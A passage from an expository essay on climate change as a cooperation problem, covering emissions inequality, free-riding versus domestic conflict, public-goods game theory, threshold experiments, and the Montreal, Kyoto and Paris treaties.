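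Emissions are also highly unequal. Between 1751 and 2017, the United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions, the European Union with the United Kingdom 22%, China 12.7%, and India, Africa and South America around 3% each. China's cumulative share has since grown because it now produces 32% of the world's yearly fossil emissions. Inequality between people has changed less. Jones reports that the richest 10% of the world's population caused 52% of emissions from 1990 to 2015, and the poorest half 7%. Oxfam's figures for 2019 were about 50% and 8%.

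Jones therefore objects to describing climate change simply as a commons risk. The description is accurate about the mechanism, but it suggests that everyone contributes and suffers alike, whereas the lowest-income countries have contributed least and are generally the most exposed. She cites an estimate that warming has raised economic inequality by 25% over half a century by helping growth in cool countries and slowing it in hot ones. Her figures are strong evidence about who ought to pay, but weaker evidence about where emissions must fall, because China and India account for so much of current emissions. India's emissions are projected to rise by 4.4% in 2026.

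Climate policies can also add to the inequality. Jones describes reservoirs for hydroelectric power that displaced marginalised communities, and ethanol policies that turned food crops into fuel and raised food prices. A badly planned mine closure can leave a whole town without work. People harmed in these ways may reasonably oppose climate policies without doubting the science.

### Conflict between states or within them

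Political scientists disagree about the main obstacle to cutting emissions. The older view is that it is free riding between states. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger used policy data, archives and interviews with political elites to argue instead that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty restrains free riders. They thought distributive conflict within each country, between those who gain and those who lose from decarbonisation, could explain this pattern without any free riding.

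Some history supports them. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, before the UN climate convention existed. When the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, in 2001, the European Union and Japan ratified it anyway. If fear of free riders had determined their decisions, the withdrawal of the largest emitter at the time should have discouraged them.

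Distributive conflict can block a policy that is in a country's own interest, even without free-riding by other countries. Suppose a clean-air law brings $1 billion in benefits to 50 million people and costs 20,000 coal workers and shareholders $400 million. The country gains $600 million, but each beneficiary gets only $20, which is too little to prompt them to campaign for the law. The coal workers and shareholders each lose $20,000, so they organise against it and the law fails.

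Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in the same journal in 2023 that such evidence does not refute free riding. The theory predicts that countries will do too little, not that they will copy one another. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide, and one country suffers 5% of it, or $10. That country would make every cut that costs less than $10 a tonne, whatever its neighbours do, and none that cost more. It would adopt some policies alone, as Finland did, and would keep them after another country withdrew. It would still forgo the cuts costing between $10 and $200 a tonne, which would benefit the world as a whole.

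Aklin and Mildenberger acknowledged that subtler versions of the free-riding theory predict much the same behaviour as distributive conflict, so counting climate policies cannot show which theory is right. Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale suggested in 2021 that the conflict is between owners of assets that climate policy would make worthless, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that warming would destroy, such as coastal property. Both groups exist in most countries and can form alliances across borders.

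Each diagnosis calls for different institutional powers. If free riding is the main problem, an international body needs to know what each country emits and be able to penalize countries that stay out, for example through tariffs. If distributive conflict is the main problem, even a treaty with perfect monitoring would achieve little in a country where the coal industry can bring down the government. Much of the work is then domestic, because a government has to compensate miners, bring new employers to their towns, and help low-carbon industries grow until they too have workers and investors to defend them.

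Recent events fit both accounts. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) says UNEP found slower emissions growth in the G20, the group of the largest economies, with the United States as a "major exception". American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered. Preliminary figures also show increases in China and Indonesia, but decreases in India, Russia and the European Union. Those decreases fit Aklin and Mildenberger's claim that governments act regardless of one another, although policies change slowly and one year proves little. But UNEP also found little overall progress in aligning national policies with pledges, as free riding predicts. Domestic conflict is probably the best explanation of which countries act, and free riding helps explain why even the willing ones do less than the world needs.

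### Whether warming could become a global catastrophe

UNEP's 2026 report projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries fulfil their climate pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also keep their long-term promises to reach net-zero emissions. Before the Paris Agreement of 2015, the world was heading for 4°C, according to Mongabay's *record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout report says* (2025). The improvement has stalled, as UNEP's projection with full pledges was 2.3°C to 2.5°C a year earlier, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). It rose because the United States formally withdrew from the agreement and estimates of past emissions were revised upward.

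Current pledges fall far short of a path back to 1.5°C. That path would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, but the pledges would deliver cuts of only 5–8% and 11–15%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Even with the required cuts, warming would first peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers should study outcomes far worse than these central projections. They gave four reasons. Climate change contributed to past mass extinctions and to the decline of some societies. It could provoke other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. Lost harvests, water shortages and economic damage could together cause failures in many countries at once. And a society weakened by warming might be unable to recover from a separate catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

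Food shortages are the clearest way climate change could kill around a tenth of humanity. Heat and drought could ruin harvests in several major grain regions in the same year. Exporting countries might then ban sales to protect their own people, as some have in past price crises, and importing countries would face shortages far greater than the harvest losses. Hunger could bring down governments, and war would interrupt planting. Each step is plausible and has happened on a smaller scale, but nobody can give a reliable probability for the whole sequence.

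Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, conclude that temperature alone is a poor measure of the danger. They suggest that 3°C of warming could be manageable in a world with good technology, high trust and close cooperation, but catastrophic in one divided by war and inequality. They would therefore ask how much climate change adds to the overall risk of collapse or extinction, rather than whether it "is" an existential risk.

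Tipping points add to the uncertainty. One candidate is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water northwards and helps keep north-western Europe mild. *A system under stress* (Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, 2026) contrasts it with asteroids. States begin a coordinated response when the chance of an asteroid impact exceeds 1%, but they have no comparable procedure for a collapse of the circulation, which the paper describes as far more likely. Scientists disagree widely about how likely a collapse is this century, so a threshold for action would be harder to define than for an asteroid, whose orbit astronomers can calculate.

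Even so, warming is very unlikely to cause human extinction. People already live in deserts and in the Arctic, warming takes decades to unfold, and even severe warming would leave large areas where crops can grow. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change within a century at about 1 in 1,000. Beard and Kemp object that he mainly asked whether direct effects would make the Earth uninhabitable, which leaves out war, famine and collapse. Their criticism of the estimate is fair, but these indirect effects are much more likely to kill large numbers of people than to kill everyone.

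In a published reply to *Climate Endgame*, Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie warned that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risk. They also considered the highest emission scenarios, which produce the most extreme outcomes, implausible. The newer projections support them on this point and weaken the *Lancet* commission's comparison described earlier, which assumed 4.4°C of warming in its worst climate future.

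*Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (Katz-Rosene, 2026) notes that emissions are now above all the main scenarios prepared for the next generation of climate models, even the one labelled "High". This is a limited cause for concern, because a bad fire season can push a single year above a curve, and the scenarios differ mostly later in the century. Stronger reasons for concern are that warming under current policies would continue after 2100, when the projections stop, and that the climate may prove more sensitive to emissions than expected.

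Research has tended to neglect warming of 3°C and above. Beard and Kemp cite a text analysis which found that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change discuss it less often than its likelihood would justify. They blame the political focus on 1.5°C and 2°C, the difficulty of studying higher temperatures, a fear of causing despair, and caution among scientists after years of fossil-fuel industry campaigns to create doubt. The panel also works by consensus, which favours statements that nobody opposes. A body set up to assess catastrophic risks would need some way to publish worst-case assessments that only a minority of its members support.

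### What has no close match in a leak or an attack

Police can try to stop a terrorist before he releases a pathogen, but they could not prevent climate change by stopping any one culprit. The oil companies that misled the public bear responsibility, and courts may yet make some of them pay, but closing any one company would mostly move its sales to competitors as long as customers wanted fuel.

Climate change also has no single moment of failure like the day a laboratory's seal breaks. By UNEP's rule of thumb, a year of emissions at the current rate adds about 0.02°C of warming, and no single year's emissions cause a famine on their own. Scientists may be able to identify even a tipping point only after the system has passed it. An alarm that starts an emergency response is useful against an outbreak, but there is therefore no obvious level of emissions that should trigger one.

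People in every country benefit from activities that emit greenhouse gases, from an Indian household with its first air conditioner to a shareholder in an American coal company. These benefits differ enormously in size and moral weight, but a government that cuts emissions has to deal with everyone who receives them. A laboratory leak, by contrast, benefits nobody, and the risky experiment behind it usually has so few supporters that a government can restrict it without changing how most people live. The farming and trade of animals is a closer biological parallel to emissions, because it is lawful business across much of the world and can expose people to new viruses.

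## Whose cooperation each risk requires

Free riding hampers emission cuts because every country's cuts count but no single country's are indispensable. For some other protective tasks, one country can determine the outcome. It can invent a vaccine for the whole world, or prevent a disease from being eradicated by failing to eliminate it at home. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledged that sorting risks by origin may identify a good policy but does not show whether governments will carry it out. That depends partly on how many governments have to act and what each gains by leaving the work to others.

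Economists treat shared protection as a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally taken the amount of a public good to be the sum of what individuals provide, and he described two other possibilities. If x₁ is the effort of the first country, x₂ that of the second, and so on, the total protection X follows one of these rules:

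- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ
- Best shot: X = the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

If three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 8, protection is 15 under summation, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 8 under the best-shot rule. A sea dyke around an island is a weakest-link good because water comes in at the lowest section, however high the rest is.

The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to relations between states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A national government can tax its citizens to pay for an army, but there is no world government to tax states, so any arrangement between states has to make contributing worthwhile for each of them.

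### Ten states and a bill of 4

Suppose ten equal states each decide whether to pay 4 towards a shared protection. The table gives each state's benefit minus its payment.

| | All ten pay | Nine pay | Only one pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation: every payment gives 1 to each state | 6 each | 9 for the state that stays out, 5 for each payer | −3 for the payer, 1 for each of the others |
| Weakest link: each state gets 10, but only if all pay | 6 each | 0 for the state that stays out, −4 for each payer | −4 for the payer, 0 for the others |
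| Best shot: one payment gives 10 to each state | 6 each | 10 for the state that stays out, 6 for each payer | 6 for the payer, 10 for each of the others |

Under summation, a state that stops paying saves 4 and loses only 1 in benefit. It gains 3 whatever the others do, so all ten states have a reason to stop, and each ends with 0 instead of 6. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Better information doesn't help, because every state already understands its position. An institution has to change the incentives, for instance by making non-payers lose more than 3 in trade.

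The weakest-link game contains no such temptation. A state that stays out while the other nine pay loses its own gain of 6. It may still hesitate to pay, because it would lose 4 if any other state failed to do so. Suppose a government believes that each of the other nine will independently pay with a probability of 90%. The chance that all nine pay is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so paying 4 brings an expected benefit of only 3.9. If the probability for each state is 95%, the chance that all nine pay rises to 63% and paying is clearly worthwhile. An institution can give governments this confidence in one another by checking every state's work and publishing the results.

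Some states may also need aid. If one poor state faced a bill of 12 instead of 4, it would refuse to pay for a benefit of 10, and the other nine would each lose their gain of 6. If those nine each contributed a third of a unit, they would cover 3 of its bill, leaving it with a gain of 1 and saving the project. They would first have to know its true costs. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, analysed weakest-link goods where each contributor knows only its own costs. They found several possible outcomes even among otherwise similar participants, and the best of these was still inefficient.

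With a best-shot good, any state would pay if it were sure that nobody else would, but each would prefer that another state paid. In an example with ten states, the good costs 4 and is worth 100 to them together. If the states can't talk and each decides at random whether to pay, paying and waiting are equally attractive when each pays with a probability of just under 10%. There is then a 36% chance that nobody pays. An institution can choose a provider and divide the cost among the ten states, at 0.4 each.

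States need to share the cost of a project when it exceeds what any one of them would gain. If a project costs 40 and benefits each of ten states by 10, no state would fund it alone, but if each paid 4, each would come out ahead by 6. Barrett's example is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which its member states fund jointly. He thought the polio vaccines were different because the United States had enough to gain from them to fund them by itself. For diseases confined to poor countries, no state has enough to gain to do the same.

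Theory predicts the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods. The ten-state numbers follow this order. Compared with paying, a lone free rider loses 6 in the weakest-link game, gains 3 under summation and gains 4 in the best-shot game. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* by having participants choose one after another under each rule, and the results strongly supported it.

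### A treaty that enforces itself

Signing a treaty does not solve the summation problem, because states can decline to join and members can withdraw after giving notice. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) therefore examines which agreements could survive without an outside enforcer. In one of its models, a treaty is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

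In the ten-state summation game, a treaty is stable with five members if members do whatever is best for them as a group and stop contributing when they would only break even. With k members contributing, each gets k − 4, so five members get 1 each. If one leaves, the other four would get 0 by continuing, so they stop, and the state that left also falls from 1 to 0. A sixth state gets 5 by staying outside and would get only 6 − 4 = 2 by joining, so it stays outside. The ten states gain 30 in total, of which the five outsiders get 25, whereas full cooperation would bring 60.

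A treaty of all ten states would collapse because its members could not credibly threaten to stop. If one state left, the other nine would still get 5 each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so the state that left could expect them to continue. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett argues more generally that a punishment has to be severe enough to deter a state and also worthwhile for those who impose it. Severe punishments usually hurt both sides, so threats to impose them are hard to believe. Two countries that share a lake can cooperate more easily, since neither has much reason to keep its side clean once the other resumes polluting.

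Some game theorists are more hopeful. Patient countries that deal with one another repeatedly can in principle sustain full cooperation by threatening to punish any defector for a long time. Barrett objected that after a defection, the other countries would be tempted to negotiate a new deal at once, because carrying out the punishment would hurt them too. Every potential defector knows this, so full cooperation among three or more countries may not be sustainable.

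He also found that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when the gains from it are largest. Changing the benefit of each payment in the ten-state game, while keeping the cost at 4, gives this result:

| Benefit of each payment to each state | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain under the treaty | Total gain if all ten paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 52 | 260 |

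When each payment is worth 3, the treaty is worthwhile for its members even if only two states join. Those two would keep paying if a third refused to join, so the third state keeps its money. The treaty does more good than in the other cases but achieves only a fifth of what is possible. A long list of signatories may therefore be a sign that a treaty requires little of its members.

Compensation alone does not solve the problem either. The five members in the original game could offer a sixth state 3 to join, the same as it gets outside, and each would still rise from 1 to 1.4. But if one of the five then left, the remaining four and the newcomer would still find it worthwhile to pay without compensation. The state that left would get 5, so each of the five would want to be the one to leave. Barrett concluded that someone must also enforce the payments.

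A broad but shallow treaty, in which every state does a little, is sometimes better than a narrow but deep one. Suppose the first half of each state's effort costs 1 and the second half costs 3. Five states making the full effort produce a total gain of 30, as before. Ten states each making half the effort produce the same benefit at a lower cost, for a total gain of 40. The smaller commitment also gives each state less reason to leave, so a milder and more credible penalty may be enough to keep it in.

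The example is harsher than reality because each state can only pay in full or not at all. Real countries can begin with emission cuts that cost almost nothing, and they make some of these without a treaty. But the example also leaves out some obstacles. When some countries cut emissions, others may feel less need to do so, and polluting industries may move to countries with weaker rules. The example also omits conflict within states over who gains and who loses.

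### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

A known threshold can turn a summation problem into something closer to a weakest-link problem. If preventing a catastrophe required payments from all ten states, each would know that its own refusal would cause the catastrophe. Climate negotiators have relied on a similar fear by describing their temperature goals as limits to dangerous change.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested whether groups of six students would contribute enough money to avoid a shared risk of loss. Each student received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. A group needed €120 by the end, an average of €20 per player. If it fell short, its members had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing the money they had kept, depending on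 the version. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

The payoffs easily explain the two weaker results. A player who paid a fair share kept €20 if the group succeeded. In a failing group, a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €20 at a 50% risk and €36 at a 10% risk, so there was little or no financial reason to reach the target. At a 90% risk, the same player could expect only €4. Half the groups still failed at that risk, which suggests that even a strong common interest does not guarantee success when people have to build up the total together.

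In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg then found that people cooperated well to avoid crossing a known threshold, even if they didn't know how much harm that would do. When they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment in which the same pair varied the amount of uncertainty.

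That experiment had groups of ten. Every player received €20, which was at risk, and another €11 to spend on chips. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. A group could buy only 100 cheap chips, so it needed expensive ones to reach a threshold of 150. Before buying chips, the players made nonbinding proposals and pledges.

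Suppose the threshold could lie anywhere in a range 100 chips wide. Each extra chip in that range costs €1 and raises the chance of safety by about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back €0.20. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would gain if everyone bought more, but no selfish player would do so. If the range were only 10 chips wide, the same chip would be worth €1.55 to its buyer.

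| Possible thresholds (chips) | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Success disappeared where the chip's value fell below its €1 price, which matches the calculation. This is discouraging for climate policy, because research that halves the uncertainty about a tipping point could leave governments' behaviour almost unchanged if the remaining range is still wide.

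Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning could help groups that began without knowing how much they needed to contribute. They recruited 240 people at an Australian university, put them in groups of six and gave each person $40. Some groups knew that they needed to contribute $120 in total over ten rounds. The others knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240, and some of these received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. A group that missed its target lost 90% of its remaining money. Among groups that knew the target, 90% contributed at least $120, which was the average target in every version. Only 30% did so when they never learned more than the initial range. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 increased this share only to 40%, while one that narrowed it to $108–132 increased it to 70%.

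The difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant, with only ten groups in each version. The narrow warning did reliably raise contributions in the second half of the game. But only two of the ten groups that received it paid the $132 needed to guarantee their safety, even though this was just $22 per person.

Talking helps in some of these games. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a 2020 experiment, found that communication helped cooperative players keep cooperating when their group fell behind, but had little effect on determined free riders. In another experiment, which Hurlstone and colleagues summarise, rich players continued to pay much less than poor ones after a start that favoured them. When players could make pledges, the rich offered to make up the difference, and groups succeeded far more often.

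Experiments like these can show whether people respond to incentives as the theory predicts. Researchers can change one condition, such as the width of a range, and hold everything else fixed, which nobody can do with governments. But the experiments cannot show how likely states are to prevent a real catastrophe. A student risks about €40 of somebody else's money for an hour and personally pays the full cost of a contribution, while a minister commits the money of voters who disagree with one another and may leave office before the benefits arrive. States also differ far more in wealth than most of these players did, and can use trade or loans to put pressure on one another. For real negotiations, the most useful result is probably the general finding that a vague danger gives each participant a weak reason to act, even when everyone wants to avoid it.

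### Classifying tasks instead of hazards

Climate change involves more than one kind of cooperation. Cutting emissions is a summation task, but inventing a cheap battery is closer to a best-shot task, because one laboratory's success can help everyone. Biology includes both eradicating diseases, which requires every country's cooperation, and inventing vaccines, which a single laboratory can do. Classifying tasks is therefore more useful than classifying whole hazards.

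| Task | How efforts combine | Who has to cooperate | What an institution has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | Summation | Enough large emitters | Make cuts pay, or make staying out costly |
| Eradicating a disease | Weakest link | Every country where it survives | Check progress and help those that can't afford the work |
| Making a vaccine | Best shot | One capable country, company or consortium | Choose a provider and share the cost |
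| Restraining the least careful AI developer | Mostly weakest link | Every developer able to build a dangerous system | Inspect all of them and remove the reward for carelessness |
| Publishing AI safety research | Best shot for a breakthrough, summation for gradual progress | At least one good research group | Fund the work and get developers to use it |

Smallpox is the only human disease that Barrett could cite as eradicated. Its eradication brought benefits of about $1.35 billion a year, mostly in lives saved in poor countries, while rich countries saved the cost of vaccination. Outside assistance was only about $100 million over roughly a decade. The programme nearly failed, although coordination should have been enough, since the last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it once every other country had done so. Some poor countries could not afford the work, and rich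 countries gave little beyond the share that the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, had made compulsory, even though they stood to gain.

Classifying a single programme can require splitting it into parts. Eliminating smallpox was a weakest-link task, but paying for it was a summation task, since a dollar from any donor was equally useful. The programme also needed basic research on whether animals could carry the virus, which one good team could do for everyone. An institution designed only to reassure governments would have lacked both the money and the research.

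The knowledge of how to make a vaccine also needs to be considered separately from the doses. Once scientists have that knowledge, any number of people can use it, unless a patent stops them. The doses are ordinary goods, because a dose given to one person is not available to another. A rich country may pay for the discovery in its own interest and still leave poorer countries without doses.

AI restraint shows that the way efforts combine does not determine the incentives. If any one of ten developers could cause a global catastrophe, the others' caution would not make the world safe, which is the weakest-link problem. But a developer can gain from carelessness, as in the earlier example of firms that skip a safety test. If carelessness is worth 7 to a developer and shared caution is worth 6, the developer will prefer carelessness. Assurance that the other nine are careful would not remove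 the temptation, and might increase it by showing how much business there is to win. Restraining such a developer requires a penalty, as in a summation game.

Safety research avoids part of this problem, because a developer that publishes a good method can still use it. A developer may still keep a method secret if the method gives it an advantage over competitors. Publication also protects nobody until developers adopt the method, and the least careful developer may be the last to do so.

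Real risks rarely follow the weakest-link rule exactly. Barrett classed defence against a bioterrorist attack as a weakest-link good because a pathogen released in one country endangers every country. Suppose nine laboratories each have a 1% chance of a dangerous release in a given year and a tenth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one release is about 18%. Bringing the worst laboratory down to 1% would cut this to below 10%, whereas making one of the others perfectly safe would cut it only to 17%. The worst laboratory deserves attention first, but improvements elsewhere still reduce the risk, which they would not do under a strict weakest-link rule.

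This also brings back some free riding. Barrett expected countries to spend too little on preventing an attack and relatively more on protecting themselves afterwards, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

Institutions can sometimes change the kind of cooperation a risk requires. Barrett suggested that a climate treaty could set standards for technologies instead of limits on emissions. If enough countries adopted the same kind of vehicle or power system, others might find it cheaper to do the same, and nobody would need to punish them. This works only for technologies that become more attractive as they spread. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, also proposed dividing the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases, so that each could have its own means of enforcement.

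Some dangers require states to hold back instead of contributing. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, added two categories to Hirshleifer's: mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do, and coordination on common standards. Solar geoengineering could require restraint because one country might be able to cool the planet alone. Other countries would have to persuade it to wait or agree with it on how much cooling to allow.

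## Climate agreements and what makes states keep them

Governments have used three kinds of treaty to protect the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer penalises non-members through trade restrictions, the Kyoto Protocol set binding emission limits for rich states, and the Paris Agreement lets every state choose its own target. Economists have proposed a fourth design, the carbon club, whose members would charge non-members for access to their markets. The European Union (EU) has applied part of that idea since January 2026.

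| Design | What members promise | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | To phase out listed chemicals by fixed dates | A committee of ten members reviews yearly national reports | Help and warnings, then possible loss of treaty rights |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Rich states keep to a fixed emission limit | Expert teams review national accounts and a committee rules on breaches | A tighter limit in the next period and exclusion from emissions trading |
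| Paris Agreement (2015) | To submit a national pledge every five years and report on it | Expert reviewers check reports, and all members take stock every five years | A committee offers help but cannot punish |
| Carbon club (proposed) | To charge at least an agreed price for carbon | Members, by means they agree among themselves | Outsiders pay a tariff |

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. These gases rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the first signatories agreed to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials need to watch only factories and ports.

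Members may not trade CFCs with non-members, and they agreed to stop importing refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from those countries. As membership grew, countries outside the treaty had fewer customers. South Korea had been expanding its CFC production but joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports. The threat of trade restrictions was believable because manufacturers inside the treaty gained when a competitor lost access to their markets. It therefore met Barrett's condition that a punishment be worthwhile for those who impose it.

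The Montreal Protocol gave poorer states ten more years to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and a fund created in 1990 pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes. If converting a refrigerator factory costs $3 million and later saves $1 million on materials, the fund pays $2 million. China and India had refused to join without such help, and both joined soon after the fund began. Donor and recipient countries hold equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee.

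Members can also tighten the rules without negotiating a new treaty. A two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and poor members can bring forward the deadline for a listed chemical, and the new date binds even members that voted against it. Adding a chemical still requires each state's ratification. In 1990, members turned the planned halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

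Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its CFC exports and tied aid to its progress, and donors then paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000. A later breach did not show up in members' reports. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should have if production had ended. Other scientists traced around half of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, and emissions fell again after a crackdown there. Scientists could detect and trace these emissions because CFC-11 mixes into air that anyone with the right instruments can sample, but a hidden stock of a pathogen gives off no such signal.

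The treaty has eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. A UN-backed scientific panel expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. CFCs also trap heat, and by common estimates the phase-out will have avoided 0.5°C to 1°C of warming by mid-century. So the treaty has probably done more for the climate than either of the climate treaties that followed. In 2016, members added hydrofluorocarbons to the controlled substances. These replaced CFCs and don't harm ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases.

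### Why ozone was easier

A few dozen factories made the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the supply. DuPont resisted regulation at first but came to support an international limit in 1986, when it was developing substitutes that it could sell for more than CFCs. Oil companies could not make a comparable switch, because oil supplied a large share of the world's energy and had no ready replacement.

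The gains from joining the ozone treaty were also unusually large. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official American estimates for that treaty with a model's estimates for Kyoto.

| Policy | Benefit to the United States ($ billion) | Cost ($ billion) | Net gain ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting CFCs alone | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |
| Cutting CFCs under the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
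| Cutting greenhouse gases under Kyoto | 12 | 325 | −313 |

The ozone benefits are mostly skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, and they would shrink if lives saved far in the future were valued less. The Kyoto benefit is small partly because the protocol covered few years and exempted large developing countries, and economists now estimate much higher damage from carbon than they did then. But no plausible revision removes the main contrast with Kyoto, which is that the United States would have gained 65 times its costs by cutting CFCs even if no other country did. At that ratio, it had little incentive to free ride. It needed the treaty to enlist other countries and to stop production from moving abroad.

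### Kyoto's binding targets

The 1992 UN climate convention included a principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which, as Jones explains, developed countries should take the lead. The Kyoto Protocol applied this by limiting only industrialised states' emissions, to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. States could trade unused allowances or earn credits by paying for cuts elsewhere.

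The Kyoto Protocol's exemption for developing countries kept out the United States, then the world's largest emitter. Before negotiators had finished the text, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also limiting developing countries. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. China, which had no limit under the protocol, later overtook the United States as the largest emitter.

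States could avoid Kyoto's penalty for exceeding their emissions limits. A state that exceeded its limit by 100 million tonnes had to deduct 130 million from its allowance in the next period, but it also negotiated its own next limit, so it could ask for one generous enough to absorb the penalty or refuse to accept one at all. Canada's emissions were far above its limit in 2011, and its environment minister put the cost of buying enough credits at about C$14 billion. Canada withdrew instead and paid nothing. Japan and Russia remained members but took no limit for the second period, which ran to 2020.

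Every state that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period to the end complied. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen counted 36 such states in a 2016 study. Nine of them had emitted more than their limits and covered the excess with credits. Much of this success came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry in the early 1990s, which had left Russia and its neighbours far below their limits before the protocol existed.

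In 2012, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr tried to isolate Kyoto's effect by comparing states with and without emissions limits. They estimated that a limit reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7% but did not reduce its carbon footprint, which includes the emissions from making its imports. Some production had moved to countries without limits. World fossil emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, and full compliance meant little because most of the increase came from states that had made no commitments.

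### Paris and the cycle of pledges

The negotiators of the Paris Agreement gave up binding emissions limits in exchange for near-universal membership. Each state has a legal duty to submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and to pursue it, but not to achieve it. Each new pledge should go further than the last. States must report their emissions and progress every two years, and experts review the reports. Every five years, members assess their collective progress towards the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C, and the results are meant to inform the next pledges.

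The hope was that publicity and peer pressure would work in place of penalties, but they have not even ensured that states submit their pledges on time. Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, yet NewClimate Institute's *the emissions gap report 2025* (2025) records that by the end of September only 60 members, responsible for 63% of emissions, had submitted or announced one with an emission target. A year later, about a third of countries still had not submitted a new pledge, according to a UNEP summary reproduced in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) on the climate blog Desdemona Despair.

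UNEP estimates world greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, counting other gases by their warming effect relative to carbon dioxide. This was 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference far too small to distinguish from measurement error. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, and by 0.8% a year over the decade to 2025. In that last decade, 63 countries cut their yearly emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

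The emissions gap is the difference between the emissions expected if states fulfil their pledges and the level consistent with a temperature goal. For 2035, Desdemona Despair gives a gap of 6 billion tonnes to a path that stays below 2°C and 16 billion to the lowest path that still returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The apparent progress on the 1.5°C gap comes only from a change in UNEP's measure. Against the earlier 1.5°C path, which had cuts starting in 2020, the gap would be 25 billion. Closing the 16 billion gap would require emissions to fall by 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035.

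The gap between what states have pledged and what their current policies would deliver has narrowed. Mail & Guardian reports that this is largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the United States left.

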